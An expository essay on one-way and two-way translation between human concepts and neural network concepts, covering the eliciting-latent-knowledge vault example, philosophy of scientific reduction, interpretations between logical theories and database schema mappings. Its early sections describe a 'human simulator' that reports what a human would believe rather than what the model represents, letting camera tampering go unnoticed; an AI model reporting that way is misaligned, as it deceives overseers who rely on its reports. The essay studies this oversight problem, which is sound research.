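# One-way and two-way translation between human concepts and AI models' concepts, and what each allows an overseer to do

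## What does it mean to translate a concept one way or two ways?

A neural network that learns to predict some part of the world develops its own internal quantities, and training doesn't force them to match the concepts people use for the same things. Anyone who wants to check the network against human purposes therefore needs a translation between its quantities and human concepts. A one-way translation lets a person look up the value of a human concept in the network's internal state, but may lose everything else in that state. A two-way translation is stronger because it loses nothing, so a person could also rebuild the whole internal state from the human description.

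The usual example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an AI system that operates the sensors and actuators of a vault with a diamond on a pedestal. The system contains a predictor, a trained network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to a human overseer. Some sequences end with the diamond gone while the camera still appears to show it, because someone has tampered with the camera or left a fake on the pedestal. To predict that misleading video accurately, the predictor must have tracked the tampering somewhere in its computation. The overseer wants to learn from that computation whether the diamond is still inside.

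Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report facts of this kind when people cannot check them from outside. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the vault report, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposal for it is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

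### Reading maps and writing maps

An ontology is the set of concepts or variables that a person or model uses to describe the world. The overseer's ontology might contain a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor instead has a variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, representing what is at that point, and no variable for the diamond's location.

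A feature is a property that a model represents internally and that one can compute from its activations, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input. "There is diamond at this point" would be a feature of the predictor. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, also use the word for people. A human feature is a higher-level property of a course of events, and a human ontology is a function that assigns to each course of events a list of feature strengths. With this definition, one can compare two ontologies by comparing two functions.

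Many of the variables in an ontology are latent, meaning that nobody observes them directly but a person or a model posits them to explain what they do observe. In the essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a long list of numbers as rolls of one biased die and infers the bias from the rolls. Bob predicts the same numbers just as well with a large neural network in which no part is labeled "bias". Alice and Bob would agree on every bet about the next roll, but the insides of their models are quite different, so agreement about observations does not settle how to translate between the models. The diamond's location is also a latent variable for an overseer who sees only video.

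A reading map is a function r from the model's internal states to human descriptions. For the vault, r is easy to write down. It searches the points in space for the diamond, then checks which of the overseer's options the diamond's coordinates fall under. A writing map is a function w in the opposite direction, from human descriptions to internal states. Given "inside the vault", w has to specify what is at every point in space.

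A one-way translation is a reading map that gives every human concept in question its correct value from the model's state. It may throw away whatever else the state contains. A two-way translation is a reading map and a writing map that undo each other:

- r(w(y)) = y for every human description y, and
- w(r(s)) = s for every internal state s.

A round trip translates a state into the other vocabulary and back, then compares the result with the original. A map in each direction does not guarantee that the two will match. Meadows (2025) draws the same distinction in logic in *Found in Translation*, a paper on when two theories are interdefinable. Two theories are mutually interpretable when each has a translation into the other. They are definitionally equivalent only if translating there and back, starting from either one, returns exactly the original structure.

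### A vault with three bits

Suppose the predictor's state has only three bits. The bit d is 1 if the diamond is inside, c is 1 if the camera shows a diamond, and k records a pattern in the wiring that the overseer has no word for. The bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which wouldn't hold in a real vault but keeps the arithmetic short. The human concept is "the diamond is inside", so the reading map is r(d, c, k) = d. It gives the right answer in all eight states, which makes it a one-way translation.

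No writing map can turn this one-way translation into a two-way one, because there are eight states and only two descriptions. Given "inside", w can return only one of the four states in which the diamond is inside. Suppose it returns the most ordinary one, (1, 1, 0), and returns (0, 0, 0) for "not inside". A round trip that starts with a human description always recovers that description. For example, "inside" is written as (1, 1, 0), which reads as "inside". But the state (1, 0, 1), where the diamond is safe, the camera fails to show it and something is going on in the wiring, reads as "inside" and comes back as (1, 1, 0), with two of its three bits wrong. Of the eight states, only (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) come back unchanged.

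In an intermediate case between one-way and two-way translation, the overseer can translate any human description into a state of the model, and translating that state back recovers the description. Translating an arbitrary state into human terms still loses information. The overseer could therefore set up any situation they can describe, provided they do not mind how the translation fills in the details they cannot describe.

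For some one-way translations, no writing map can return a state for every form. Suppose the overseer's form has separate boxes for "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", and the predictor tracks a single diamond, which is in one place at a time. The reading map fills in the form correctly for every state, but it never ticks both boxes, so a writing map has no state to return for a form with both ticked.

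Conditional entropy puts a number on what a translation loses. The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. The conditional entropy H(Y|M) is the average number of bits still needed to specify Y for someone who already has the value of M:

H(Y|M) = −Σ p(y, m) log₂ p(y|m), summed over all pairs of values.

Let M be the three-bit state and Y the human concept. Given the state, the correct answer has probability 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, H(Y|M) = 0. In the other direction, someone who learns only that the diamond is inside faces four possible states, each with probability 1/4, and −log₂(1/4) = 2. The same holds if the diamond is not inside, so H(M|Y) = 2 bits. The state holds 3 bits, and the concept accounts for 1 of them, which leaves 2. An exact one-way translation requires H(Y|M) = 0, and an exact two-way translation also requires H(M|Y)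 = 0.

Conditional entropies are rarely exactly zero outside toy examples, so Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, count one variable as approximately a function of another when its conditional entropy given the other is at most some small number ε. When the bound holds in both directions, they call the two variables approximately isomorphic. Suppose the predictor's diamond bit disagrees with the real diamond in a random 1% of cases. Then H(Y|M) is about 0.08 bits, which most people would call a good approximate reading, but H(M|Y) is about 2.08 bits, which is far too high for even an approximate two-way translation.

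Conditional entropy is an average, so ε can be small even when the state leaves the answer uncertain in important cases. If the state settles the answer in all but 1 in 10,000 cases, and leaves it as uncertain as a coin toss in the rest, the conditional entropy is only 0.0001 bits, but the exceptions might be exactly the robberies. The average also depends on which situations it includes. If the bits are independent and fair, the camera bit c gives no information about the diamond, and H(Y|c) is a full bit. If we include only situations in which the camera is honest, c and d always agree, so H(Y|c) drops to 0. A claim that one variable determines another therefore needs to specify the range of situations it covers.

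### Which way does a translation run?

People often disagree about which direction these maps run, and frequently both sides are right, because the same translation runs one way as a definition and the other way when it is applied. In the original vault, "the diamond is inside" means that some point within the walls contains diamond. This rule defines a human term in the predictor's vocabulary, so the definition runs from human to model. When the rule is applied to a particular state, it takes the values at the various points and returns the answer "inside", so the application runs from model to human.

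The same reversal occurs in logic, where a model of a theory is a structure in which the theory's sentences are true. Suppose every item in the vocabulary of one theory, S, has a translation into the language of another, T. Meadows explains that one can then define a model of S inside any model of T. The translation takes words from S to T, but it takes structures from T to S. If S is the human's theory and T is the network's, this is the vault rule again.

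Lang and Forré use linear algebra to separate the two directions of translation. Their "ontology translation" Ψ is a matrix that turns the strengths of a model's features into the strengths of a human's features. Its transpose, Φ, turns how much the person likes or dislikes each human feature into weights on the model's features. In the three-bit vault, Ψ is the single row (1, 0, 0), which turns the state (1, 0, 1) into the value 1. If the overseer gives 5 points for a diamond that is inside, Φ turns that 5 into the weights (5, 0, 0) on d, c and k. The state then scores 5 whether it is evaluated in human terms, 5 × 1, or in the model's terms, 5 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 1. Lang and Forré prove that a suitable Ψ exists exactly when a suitable Φ does.

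So Φ adds no information to Ψ, and in particular it is not a writing map. It converts one list of prices into another, whereas a writing map converts a description of the vault into a state of the model. Definitions, evaluations and writing maps all have an arrow from human to model, but only writing maps require more than a one-way translation provides. Using "reading" and "writing" to describe where the values go avoids most of the confusion.

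### Whether a translation exists, whether anyone has it, and whether anyone can tell

A reading map may exist even if nobody has found it, and someone may have found the right map without being able to know that it is right. People making claims about translation often confuse whether a map exists, whether anyone has found it, and whether anyone can know it is right.

A faithful map may not exist. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* allows that a network's ontology could in principle be totally different from a human's, but reports that current interpretability results make this look unlikely. Even when a map provably exists, it can be hard to compute. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied decoder-only transformers, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They proved that, with probability one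 over the random starting weights, two different prompts never produce the same internal state at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this. The last state therefore determines the entire prompt. But their recovery algorithm needs the internal states at every position in the text. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the given state. They had no efficient way to recover the prompt from the last state alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise says that the proof guarantees a single correct answer, but that finding it efficiently is difficult.

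Prompt recovery has a major advantage: anyone can check the result by running the proposed text through the model and seeing whether the same states appear. Translations into human concepts cannot be tested this way. But a prompt is not a concept, and recovering it does not show what the model computed from it.

The result of Nikolaou and colleagues also shows how little the existence of a translation can mean. If the state determines the prompt, then any way of labelling prompts is some function of the state, even whether the prompt has an odd number of letters. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something similar for whole algorithms. They examined causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher chooses a map that matches parts of the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables,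 overwrites one of those parts, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network passes the test for any algorithm. They also ran the test on language models with random, untrained weights, using a task that involves picking out the indirect object of a sentence. The maps scored 100 per cent even though the models could not do the task. The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, but Sutter and colleagues point out that some features appear to be encoded non-linearly, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

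Verifying a reading map is a separate problem, because a developer could have the right one without any evidence that favours it over a wrong one. The overseer can supply reliable labels only for cases where people can tell what happened. In the three-bit vault, suppose those are the four of the eight states where the camera is accurate (c = d). Of the 2⁸ = 256 possible yes-or-no functions of the state, 2⁴ = 16 match every label. One of these reads d. Another reads c, so it gives the wrong answer whenever the camera misleads. Christiano and colleagues use "direct translator" for a component that learns to answer from what the model represents as true, and "human simulator" for one that answers as a person watching the video would. If the labels contain no mistakes, both fit them perfectly.

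*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a model interpretable to a person under a given translation if two routes to an answer agree for every possible input. On the first route, the model computes its answer and the translation puts that answer into human terms. On the second, the translation puts the inputs into human terms and the person works out the answer. In the paper's example, the model sees a printed digit, the translated inputs are "is it a one?" and "is it red?", and the answer is whether the number is even. Checking that the routes agree on a sample of inputs, however large, does not guarantee that they agree on the rest, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size. There are already 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

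Barbiero and colleagues prove that the check becomes shorter when a small set of concepts contains all the information relevant to the task, because one can then go through combinations of concepts and ignore the pixels. The theorem also requires that the translation of each of those concepts already be sound, which is what the overseer of the vault is unsure about.

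## Does reducing one theory to another require a match in both directions?

Philosophers of science say that one theory reduces to another when the laws of the first follow from the second, which explains them. The two theories usually use different terms, so a reduction needs extra statements linking the terms of one to the terms of the other. Philosophers disagree about whether those links have to run in both directions.

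### Temperature and moving molecules

Most of the debate starts from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel calls the theory that needs explaining the secondary science, and the theory that does the explaining the primary science. Suppose a term A appears in the laws of the secondary science but nowhere in the primary science. Ordinary deduction does not lead to a conclusion about A from premises that never mention it, so Nagel sets two conditions:

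- Connectability: someone must add assumptions that relate what A stands for to things the primary science already describes.
- Derivability: given those assumptions, all the laws of the secondary science must follow logically from the primary science.

Philosophers call the added assumptions bridge laws. In Nagel's main example the secondary science is thermodynamics, the primary science is mechanics, and A is temperature. The law to derive is the Boyle–Charles law for an ideal gas, pV = kT, where p is pressure, V is volume, T is absolute temperature and k is a constant for a given mass of gas. Mechanics has terms for pressure and volume but none for temperature. In outline, the derivation goes like this:

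1. Treat the gas as a very large number of elastic spheres of equal mass, tiny compared with the distances between them, which exert forces only when they hit each other or the walls.
2. Nobody can measure where each molecule is and how fast it moves, so assume that a molecule is equally likely to be in any small cell of positions and velocities.
3. Take the pressure to be the average rate at which the molecules transfer momentum to each unit of wall. Newton's laws then give pV = 2E/3, where E is the kinetic energy of all the molecules, that is, their number times the mean.
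4. Add the bridge law 2E/3 = kT, which makes absolute temperature proportional to mean kinetic energy. Substituting this into step 3 gives pV = kT.

Nagel thinks the bridge law in step 4 could be a convention or an empirical hypothesis, depending on how physicists set out the theory. It isn't a truth about meanings, since someone who says that the milk is at 10 °C is not talking about molecules. If the bridge law is the only link between molecular energy and anything measurable, no experiment can test it, and it works as a convention. If physicists also connect the theory to measurements of viscosity or heat flow, they can test the law by calculating the mean kinetic energy from those measurements and comparing it with the thermometer reading. Similarly, people can only stipulate that a reading map for a neural network is right unless they have a second way to get the answer it gives.

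Derivability alone is also too easy to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* notes that, under the formal conditions, every theory reduces to itself and to any inconsistent theory. Nagel therefore required independent evidence for the premises. The kinetic theory had some, because the quantitative relations chemists had already found in reactions supported the existence of molecules. Nagel thought physicists would probably have regarded the bridge law as ad hoc if the theory had yielded only the Boyle–Charles law.

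### Must a bridge law hold in both directions?

A law of the secondary science, "whenever S₁, then S₂", does not follow from a law of the primary science, "whenever P₁, then P₂", if the bridge laws are only the one-way conditionals "if P₁, then S₁" and "if P₂, then S₂". As Nagel notes in a footnote, S₁ might also occur without P₁, and the premises don't establish whether S₂ follows in those cases. The biconditional "S₁ if and only if P₁" would allow the derivation, since one can then replace S₁ with P₁ wherever it appears.

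A single secondary law can be derived without biconditional bridge laws. "If S₁, then S₂" follows from "if S₁, then P₁", "whenever P₁, then P₂" and "if P₂, then S₂", where each bridge law runs only one way. But S₂ may also be the starting point of another law, and deriving that one requires a conditional from S₂ back to P₂. When the laws of a science form chains like this, most of its terms need biconditionals.

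Each entry in a reading map has the one-way form "if the state is P, then the concept applies". A complete reading map covers every state, so its entries together form a biconditional, in which the concept applies if and only if the state is one of those listed for it. The list might be enormous and have no pattern, and much of the later debate is about whether such a list would count as a reduction.

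A reduction can meet all of Nagel's conditions and still translate states in only one direction, even when a biconditional links the terms of the two theories. Two molecules with energies of 1 and 3 units have the same mean energy as two molecules with 2 units each, so nobody can recover the motions from the temperature. Nagel also doesn't require each term of mechanics to have a matching term in thermodynamics. Thomas Kuhn argued that a person might still learn a term that has no match, without translating it.

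When scientists reduce the behaviour of a whole to that of its parts, people expect an asymmetry. The gas law is evidence for the kinetic hypothesis, but one should not be able to derive the hypothesis from the gas law. If this expectation is right, Theo Kuipers (1982) suspected, the usual bridge law is too strong as a postulate of reduction, even if it is true. That law, the equation 2E/3 = kT in step 4, also works backwards. Combined with the gas law, pV = kT, it gives pV = 2E/3, the mechanical result of step 3. This recovers only an equation about total energy, though, and not the elastic spheres or their velocities.

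Biconditionals also differ in what makes them true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one that holds by coincidence is too weak for a reduction. One that holds by a law of nature supports predictions about gases that nobody has measured, but it doesn't explain why temperature and molecular energy always go together. An identity would remove the need for an explanation, because if the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, they are the same thing. Some philosophers, such as Lawrence Sklar, have favoured identities, while Nagel's later work allowed both identities and lawful relations. Needham (2010), in *Nagel's analysis of reduction*, denies that the temperature of a gas reduces to mean molecular kinetic energy at all. For someone who only wants to read off correct values, a lawful correlation works as well as an identity.

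### One kind, many physical forms

The best-known argument against reduction is that a single higher-level kind can take many physical forms, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) illustrates this with Gresham's law, the claim in economics that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of them all would be a long list joined by "or".

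Fodor grants that an immortal physicist who had watched every exchange in history could compile such a list, but it would not be a bridge law. A law has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones, including currencies that nobody has invented. Fodor also holds that the terms in a law must pick out natural kinds, by which he means, roughly, the kinds that figure in a science's own laws. Physics has no laws about the category "wampum or dollar bills or cheques", so that category is not a natural kind in physics.

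The second reason depends on Fodor's view that joining two laws with "or" need not produce another law. He thinks it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. It follows that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but he does not count that as a law. He admits that others need not agree, but anyone who does count it as a law gives up his way of identifying natural kinds, and he has no alternative to offer.

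Fodor accepts that physics can explain why Gresham's law holds. Suppose every S₁ event is a P₁ event or a P₂ event, P₁ events always lead to Q₁ events, P₂ events always lead to Q₂ events, and all Q₁ and Q₂ events are S₂ events. Then S₁ events always lead to S₂ events. Fodor recommends this derivation as a better picture of how the sciences fit together. It also explains why economic or psychological laws have exceptions, since some physical form of S₁ may fail to lead to any form of S₂. The derivation shows that the regularity holds without supplying a single physical law to replace it, so Fodor's disagreement with people who think disjunctive bridge laws are enough is partly about the word "reduction".

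Elliott Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, takes reductionists to claim both that physics can explain every individual event the other sciences explain and that it can explain every law of those sciences. Many philosophers believed that multiple realisation had refuted both claims, but Sober criticises that argument. The derivation above supports him at least to the extent that joining many alternatives with "or" makes an explanation clumsy but leaves the inference valid.

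Jaegwon Kim's reply to Fodor was more critical of the higher-level sciences. Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite, and studying jadeite reveals little about nephrite. Kim argued that if the physical forms of pain have equally little in common, then evidence about pain in one species is not evidence about pain in another, and there is no general science of pain for Fodor to protect. On his view, pain can only be reduced separately for each kind of creature. Ruth Garrett Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, similarly concludes that if psychological terms name properties with many realisations, the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots are different sciences.

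In a reply to Kim, Fodor asked why there is anything except physics. Barry Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, observes that Fodor wavers between two senses in which the other sciences are autonomous, one about what people can know and one about how the world is. In his 1974 paper, Fodor clearly meant the second. He wrote that even if brains were easy to inspect, neurology might not contain the kinds that psychology needs.

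Kim's point has a direct counterpart for neural networks. A reading map fitted to one network is a local bridge law. It can be exactly right for that network and still give no information about where another network represents the same concept.

### Corrected theories and approximate bridges

Another problem with strict derivation is that the laws scientists want to reduce are often slightly false. The Boyle–Charles law, for example, fits real gases well only far above the temperatures at which they liquefy. True premises cannot entail a false law, so a strict reading of Nagel's conditions would rule out many of the usual examples of reduction.

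Kenneth Schaffner amended the account to deal with this. In his version, one derives a corrected form of the old theory, stated in the new theory's vocabulary. Marko Tešić calls this derived theory a "close cousin" of the original. Schaffner also allowed reductions to be partial. He pointed out that even the reduction of optics to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, one of the most successful in physics, fails at some points.

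Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend Nagel's approach as the right analysis of how theories relate. They argue that the familiar objections either fail on inspection or raise substantive philosophical questions without refuting the account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also take the weaker view of bridge laws, on which a correlation that holds by natural law is enough. This defence seems reasonable, but it makes reduction a matter of degree. Someone has to decide how closely the derived theory must resemble the original, and the answer will depend on what they want to use it for.

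### Supervenience and usable reduction

Most philosophers who reject reduction still accept a weaker relation called supervenience. Economic facts supervene on physical facts if no two situations can differ economically without differing physically. The economic facts are then a function of the complete physical state, so a reading map from physical to economic facts exists, though perhaps nobody could write it down.

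Suppose a concept depends on 40 yes-or-no features of a state. If the dependence has no pattern, the only way to specify it is a table with 2⁴⁰ rows (about 1.1 trillion), and filling in half of them correctly would not help with the other half. A gas has vastly more than 40 features, but the rule for its mean kinetic energy is short: add up the molecules' kinetic energies and divide by the number of molecules. So when a concept supervenes on a state, whether the reduction is usable depends much more on how compactly people can express the function than on the size of the state.

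*Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* explicitly states a related requirement, that each concept in the reduced theory must correspond to a concept in the reducing theory that covers the same cases and is suitable for use in the reducing theory's laws. A complete table would meet the first condition. The second condition lets people apply the concept to cases they have not yet listed, which an overseer worried about novel forms of tampering needs to do.

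### Four grades of interpretation

Logicians study translation between theories with fully explicit axioms, so they can state exactly what a translation preserves. Enayat (2017), in *Variations on a Visserian Theme*, defines an interpretation of a theory U in a theory V. A formula δ(x) in the language of V picks out the objects that stand in for the objects of U, and each basic predicate of U is translated as a formula of V. "And", "or" and "not" stay as they are. "For all x" becomes "for all x that satisfy δ", and "there is an x" becomes "there is an x that satisfies δ". V must prove the translation of every axiom of U, meaning that each translated axiom follows from the axioms of V. Logicians also call this a relative interpretation, because it restricts the quantifiers to δ.

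If a theory V interprets a theory U by proving the translation of each of U's axioms, V also proves the translation of every theorem of U, as Kaye and Wong (2007) note in *On Interpretations of Arithmetic and Set Theory*. But V may also prove the translation of a sentence that U neither proves nor refutes. The definition also allows translations other than the intended one, which is why unintended interpretations of a network are a problem for anyone trying to elicit its knowledge.

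Stronger grades add conditions on translating there and back. Two structures are isomorphic if they differ only in which objects play which roles. A symmetry of a structure is a rearrangement of its objects that leaves all its relations unchanged.

| Grade | What it requires | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Relative interpretation of U in V | V proves the translation of each axiom of U | Theorems of U; if V is consistent, so is U |
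| Mutual interpretation | An interpretation in each direction | Consistency in both directions |
| Bi-interpretation | An interpretation in each direction; both round trips return an isomorphic copy, and a formula defines the isomorphism | Structure up to a change of objects, including symmetries |
| Definitional equivalence | An interpretation in each direction; both round trips return exactly the original structure | The objects themselves and every definable relation on them |

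Enayat also describes a case between mutual interpretation and bi-interpretation. U is a retract of V if round trips that start from U return an isomorphic copy, even if those that start from V do not. The three-bit vault was an example, with the human descriptions as U.

One theory can have an interpretation in another without the reverse being true. Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for adding and multiplying natural numbers, along with induction for every formula in its language. The theory ACA₀ adds sets of numbers, but proves no new sentences about numbers alone. PA has an interpretation in ACA₀, since one can ignore the sets, but ACA₀ has none in PA. If it had one, finitely many axioms of PA would be enough to prove the translations of ACA₀'s axioms, because ACA₀ has a finite list of axioms. PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, so it would also prove that ACA₀ is consistent.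 Since ACA₀ contains PA, it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent theory of this kind.

Set theories are often mutually interpretable but rarely bi-interpretable. Freire and Hamkins (2020), in *Bi-interpretation in Weak Set Theories*, cite a theorem of Enayat's that two different theories extending ZF, the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, are never bi-interpretable. But theories that contradict each other can be mutually interpretable. For example, ZF with the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, which concerns how many real numbers there are, can interpret the same theory with the hypothesis negated, and vice versa. Being able to translate a rival theory into one's own vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that the two theories agree.

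The gap between bi-interpretation and definitional equivalence is narrower. *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-interpretability Apart* (Chen and Meadows, 2025) gives a small example. The axioms of a theory T require infinitely many objects and nothing else. A second theory, S, has the same axioms plus a name, c, for one object. Discarding the object that c names gets from S to T. Getting from T to S requires an extra object, which can be built from triples of the old objects. A triple whose last two entries are equal stands for its first entry, and all other triples together stand for the new object c. Both round trips return isomorphic copies, so T and S are bi-interpretable. Definitional equivalence would also require a formula in the language of T that singles out one object to be c, but no such formula exists because the objects are indistinguishable in that language.

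Chen and Meadows also discuss a pair of theories that mathematicians actually use: second-order arithmetic, which covers numbers and sets of numbers, and a set theory in which every set is countable. Mathematicians translate a set into arithmetic as a relation on numbers that mirrors the set's membership structure. Many relations mirror the same set, and the arithmetic has no general formula for choosing one. The two theories are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent. Bi-interpretability is close enough for most mathematical purposes, and Chen and Meadows regard it as good evidence that two theories are informally equivalent.

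### Numbers and finite sets

The clearest example of a round trip that fails involves PA and the theory of finite sets. Mathematicians had long repeated that the two are equivalent, with interpretations in both directions that undo each other. Kaye and Wong worked out the details and found that this depends on exactly which axioms the set theory has. They started with ZF−inf, which has the axioms of extensionality, empty set, pairing, union, separation, replacement, power set and foundation, and the negation of the axiom of infinity.

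Wilhelm Ackermann showed in 1937 how to treat numbers as sets. Write m in binary and count its digits from the right, starting at 0. The number n is a member of m if digit n is 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it is the set {0, 2}. 0 is the empty set, 1 is {0}, 2 is {1} and 3 is {0, 1}. With this definition of membership, PA proves all the axioms of ZF−inf.

In the opposite direction, sets can represent numbers. Zero is the empty set, and each later number is the set of the numbers before it. Set theorists call these sets ordinals, and in ZF−inf they satisfy the axioms of PA. So PA and ZF−inf are mutually interpretable, and if either is consistent, both are.

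We can now start with the numbers, turn them into sets by Ackermann's method, and look for the ordinals among those sets. Zero is still 0 and one is still 1. Two is the set {0, 1}, which is the number 3. Three is the set {0, 1, 3}, which is the number 2⁰ + 2¹ + 2³ = 11. Four is 2059. The resulting copy of the number line is 0, 1, 3, 11, 2059 and so on. It skips most of the original numbers but has the same structure, and a simple rule matches the two. If g(n) is the number that now represents n, then g(n + 1) = g(n) + 2^g(n).

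A round trip from sets to numbers and back can permanently lose some of the sets. Kaye and Wong sketch a model of ZF−inf, which they credit to Mancini, that contains an endless chain. The construction starts from the ordinary finite sets and pairs each ordinal n with the set {n + 1}. In the new model, each paired set has the members its partner used to have, and all other sets keep their members. The set that used to be 0 now has 1 as its only member, 1 has 2 as its only member, 2 has 3, and so on without end. Every set is still finite, and all the axioms of ZF−inf still hold. But extracting the ordinals from this model and rebuilding sets from them by Ackermann's method produces only the sets that can be built up in stages from the empty set, so the chain is lost.

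Each of the two interpretations does what an interpretation must, which is to turn every theorem of one theory into a theorem of the other. Together they still do not amount to a two-way translation. Someone who tested only round trips that start from numbers would find that they all worked, and would miss the problem with round trips that start from the other theory. Similarly, an overseer who tests a translation by writing human descriptions into a model and reading them back has not tested whether the model's own concepts survive translation into human terms and back.

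No other pair of interpretations can recover the chain. Enayat, Schmerl and Visser (2011), in *ω-models of finite set theory*, proved that any group of symmetries can be the symmetry group of some model of this set theory. So some model has a symmetry that moves some sets and, when applied twice, puts them all back. If a formula defines numbers inside that model, the symmetry acts on those numbers too. Numbers come in order, so a symmetry that moved a number up would move it further up the second time, and similarly for down. Since applying the symmetry twice restores everything, every number must stay where it is, and so must any sets rebuilt from the numbers. If a formula matched the rebuilt sets with the originals, the originals would have to stay where they are too, but the symmetry moves some of them. The theories are therefore not bi-interpretable, and ZF−inf is not even a retract of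 PA.

Kaye and Wong repair the equivalence with one more axiom, transitive containment. A set is transitive if it contains all the members of its members, and the axiom requires every set to be a subset of a transitive set. The chain violates it, because a transitive set that contained 1 would also have to contain 2, 3 and everything after them, and no set in the model is infinite. With the new axiom, one can assign a number to every set by the rule

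p(x) = the sum of 2^p(y) over all members y of x.

The empty set gets 0, {∅} gets 2⁰ = 1 and {∅, {∅}} gets 2⁰ + 2¹ = 3. The rule would never reach a starting value on the endless chain, but where transitive containment holds, it pairs every set with exactly one number and every number with exactly one set. All sets, not just the ordinals, can then serve as numbers, and Kaye and Wong prove that this interpretation and Ackermann's undo each other exactly. The extra axiom makes this possible by excluding the sets that had no counterpart among the numbers, though Kaye and Wong add that the models it excludes are arguably the interesting ones.

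## What does database theory say about questions asked through a mapping that loses information?

When people copy data from one database into another, the copy often leaves things out. Database theorists have studied which questions someone can still answer from the copy, how much of the original they can rebuild, and whether they can change the original by editing the copy. An overseer who has a human description of a network's state may want to do the same three things.

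### Copying part of a table

A schema is the list of tables in a database, with their columns, and an instance is a particular set of rows filling those tables. The source schema of an imaginary company has one table, Employee(name, department, salary), with salaries in thousands:

| Name | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sales | 40 |
| Ben | Sales | 55 |
| Carla | Legal | 55 |

A second database, the target, has only the table Works(name, department). A schema mapping specifies how the data in the source relate to the data in the target. Here one rule is enough:

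Employee(n, d, s) → Works(n, d)

For every row of Employee, Works must contain a row with the same name and department. Rules like this are called source-to-target dependencies. *Data exchange* (Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues, 2005) defines a solution for a given source instance as a target instance that satisfies all the rules and any constraints on the target itself.

The Employee table has many solutions. The obvious one has the rows (Ana, Sales), (Ben, Sales) and (Carla, Legal). A Works table that also contains (Dan, Legal) is a solution too, because the rule doesn't forbid extra rows. A rule can also require a value without specifying it. If Works had an office column and the rule required every employee to have an office, each row would need a placeholder for the unknown office, which Fagin and colleagues call a labelled null.

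A universal solution contains nothing beyond what the rules require. More exactly, for any other solution, you can turn every row of the universal solution into a row of that solution by replacing only nulls. The three-row Works table is universal, but the table with Dan isn't, because Dan is an ordinary value and the three-row table has no row for him.

A procedure called the chase builds a universal solution by applying the rules one at a time, adding rows with fresh nulls where a value is unknown and merging values that a constraint requires to be equal. The chase fails if it has to merge two different ordinary values, as when each person may have only one department but the source lists Ana in both Sales and Legal. In that case, no solution exists. The chase may also never end. If every department needs a manager, and every manager needs a department of their own to work in, it can keep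 adding unknown managers and departments forever. Fagin and colleagues give a condition on the target's constraints that guarantees the chase finishes in polynomial time.

### Certain answers

A question about the target can have different answers in different solutions. Database theorists usually accept only the certain answers, those that hold in every solution. For "who works in Sales?", the certain answers are Ana and Ben. The source gives the same two names, so the target has lost nothing needed to answer this question.

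The question "Is Carla the only person in Legal?" has no certain "yes", even though the three-row table lists nobody else there, because another solution might list Dan there too. *Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings* (Arenas, Pérez and colleagues, 2009) describes a stricter interpretation of the rules, proposed by Leonid Libkin, in which a row counts only if some rule and some source row justify it. Nothing justifies Dan's row, so on this interpretation Carla is certainly the only one. Similarly, a description of a network's state that doesn't mention tampering is evidence against tampering only if the reading map reports all the tampering that the state represents.

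Certain answers are easy to compute for conjunctive queries, which ask for rows that fit a pattern described with "and" and "there is", but not "or" or "not". Fagin and colleagues prove that running such a query on any universal solution and discarding the answers that contain nulls gives exactly the certain answers. The method also works for several conjunctive queries joined by "or". Only universal solutions give the right result for every conjunctive query.

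"Who earns more than 50?" is a different kind of problem, because Works has no column for salaries. Someone who has only the Works table would first have to translate it back into an Employee table. The natural reverse rule is

Works(n, d) → there is an s such that Employee(n, d, s),

which brings back (Ana, Sales, N₁), (Ben, Sales, N₂) and (Carla, Legal, N₃), where the Ns are nulls. Nobody is a certain answer to the question about salaries.

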